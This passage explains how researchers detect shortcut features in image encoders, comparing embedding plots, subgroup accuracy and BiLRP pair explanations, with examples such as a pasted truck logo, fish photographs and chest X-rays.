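Kauffmann and colleagues also looked for the logo with a t-SNE map, the two-dimensional plot of embeddings that had separated the X-rays by source. They added a copy of every truck photograph with a logo pasted in, and coloured each point by whether its image had the logo. CLIP's embeddings of images with and without the logo formed separate clusters, but the other encoders' embeddings did not. The researchers could confirm the fault this way only because they already knew to test for the logo.

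Plots can also mislead when the suspicious feature and the relevant one occur together. In the plots of the fish photographs, every encoder placed images with people close together. People appear mostly with certain species, so an encoder that recognised only fish would group many of these photographs too. BiLRP can distinguish the two explanations because its lines end either on the people or on the fish.

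| Method | What the user must know beforehand | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding plot | Which feature or source to colour | Whether embeddings group by it |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Class labels and a subgroup for each image | How much performance differs |
| Pair explanation | Which pairs to inspect | Which features support their similarity |

Only accuracy by subgroup measures harm, but Pathak and colleagues note that it needs labelled subgroups and works best with large samples. A pair explanation can be produced before anyone has thought of a subgroup to test. In the X-ray study, for example, the researchers found the accuracy gap only after they split the test set by source.

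A person still has to recognise the highlighted feature as an artifact, which is easy for a logo or a line of text but much harder for the plain borders of aeroplane photographs. Someone without medical training may dismiss a mark on a scan that a radiologist would consider informative, or accept a pattern in the lungs that the scanner produced.
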